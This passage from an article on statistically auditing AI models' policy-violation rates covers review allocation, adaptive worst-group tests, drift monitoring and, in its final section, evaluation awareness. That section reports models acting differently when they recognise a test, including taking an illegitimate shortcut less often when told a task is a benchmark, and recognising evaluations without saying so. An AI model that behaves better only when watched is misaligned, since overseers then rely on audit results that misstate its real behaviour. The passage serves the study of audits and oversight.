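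The reserve reduces precision more when the judge would otherwise have saved more reviews. With the sharper judge, reserving half the budget makes 300 reviews about as informative as 200 under pure Neyman allocation, and reserving a quarter loses the equivalent of about 40 reviews. With the original judge, reserving half raises the standard error only from 0.31 to 0.32 points, because Neyman allocation already assigns most reviews to passed outputs. Reserving a quarter to a half of the budget looks worth the lost precision in both cases.

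Li and colleagues instead set the share from data, using an initial batch of random labels to estimate where the predictions are wrong. That batch counts towards the budget, and they warn that the result is sensitive to how much estimation error the method allows for. In the running example, 50 random reviews would contain no violations about two thirds of the time, so the auditor would learn very little from them about where the judge fails. An auditor with 300 reviews should probably fix the share in advance.

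### Searching for the worst group

The auditor can also look for the most harmful shift. If no request becomes more than G times as common in use as in the audited sample, then in the worst case all use falls on the riskiest 1/G of requests. The model is safe under every such shift exactly when every group containing at least 1/G of requests has a rate within the limit. In the running example with G = 2, if only the judge's flag distinguishes the outputs, the worst half consists of the 400 flagged outputs and 9,600 others. Its rate is 1.39%, the same as before.

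*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of claim while letting the auditor choose each case based on earlier results. The auditor picks a group that looks weak, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the model performs below a threshold there. If every group above a minimum size meets the threshold, the auditor can't expect to make money, however they choose the groups. A wealth of 20 is therefore valid evidence that some group fails, even if the auditor searched opportunistically.

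Passing a model is harder to justify. The auditor also bets against a second hypothesis, that the search will end up in a failing group, and passes the model if this bet succeeds. The researchers prove that no valid test can usefully pass a model before using up a search budget fixed in advance. A pass means only that this particular search did not end up in a failing group. To conclude that every sufficiently large group is acceptable, the auditor needs a search strategy that would eventually find a failing group if one existed.

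Their experiments show how much this condition matters. They gave a simulated model a weakness in chemistry questions. An auditor who knew about this weakness needed only 15 to 25 answers to expose it, while auditors who followed plans fixed in advance often passed the model. On a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories where the system was least accurate and needed fewer cases than the fixed plans did.

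In both experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of cases, which corresponds to G = 20. That would be a severe standard with a 1% limit on violations, because the worst 5% of the running example's pool includes every flagged output and has a violation rate of about 12%.

### Reviews after release

No plan for reviewing the old pool can reveal later changes in the model's answers, so the auditor needs fresh reviews. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) sample outputs for review uniformly at random from a recent window of live traffic and calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds the target, the system hands cases to people, and the operator may restore an earlier version or retrain. The bound holds under any kind of drift because the sample is random. However, a 1% limit would require at least 299 reviews with no errors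 in every window, so weekly windows would use up the running example's whole budget each week.

Cheaper monitoring reacts slowly. In experiments by Priye and colleagues, a monitor that checked 2,000 cases detected a 2.5% change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time.

Windows also matter for sequential tests. Balachandran tested DISCERN, his method for certifying that an update has not made a model worse, on streams of inputs that changed over time. Without restarts, the guarantee covers only a weighted average over the whole audit, so a good earlier period can hide a bad recent one. He therefore restarted the interval every 2,000 inputs and compared the miscoverage, the share of intervals that excluded the true value, which was supposed to be at most 0.05.

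| Change over time | One continuous interval | Restarted every 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth drift | 0.063 | 0.0001 |
| Adversarial bursts | 0.156 | 0.065 |

Restarting solved the problem for smooth drift and reduced it for bursts. The remaining excess came from bursts shorter than a window. Shorter windows would track these bursts more closely but require more labels, and Balachandran does not settle on a length.

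The fall from 0.156 to 0.065 overstates the improvement because the two columns count different things. The first is the share of 429 streams in which the interval was ever wrong, and the second is the share of 8,580 windows, 20 per stream, in which it was wrong. A rate of 0.065 per window means an average of 1.3 wrong windows per stream. Restarting makes each interval fairly reliable for its own period, but an operator who acts on every one should expect some mistakes over a long deployment.

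### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in an audit because it detects that it is being tested. The same request then produces violations at a different rate in the audit than in use. Every output in the pool comes from the audit, so no choice of which ones to review can correct the difference.

Conventional tests are easy for models to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each type of standard evaluation, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged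 to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes this work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative. If recognising an audit reduced policy violations by the same proportion as Fable 5.2's shortcuts, an audited rate of 0.8% could correspond to nearly 4% in use.

Models can also behave worse in evaluations than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved the results when the description was correct and worsened them when it was not. An audit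 of such models could overstate the violation rate and lead to a wrong block, so the auditor cannot simply tighten the limit to allow for models recognizing the audit.

Developers often check what a model writes for signs that it recognises a test, but this can miss many cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

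Anthropic has also looked for signs of test recognition inside its models. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company linked such signs to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour, and an auditor would need both to adjust a violation rate.

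The most practical remedy is to build a pool that looks like real use. In the simulated deployments, all three measures of test recognition were within 2.6 times their rates in real traffic. The auditor can also run the same requests with and without a cue that reveals the test, and have the judge count violations in both sets. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the audited rate, but a small one would be weaker evidence for trusting it, because the model may have recognised the test without the cue.
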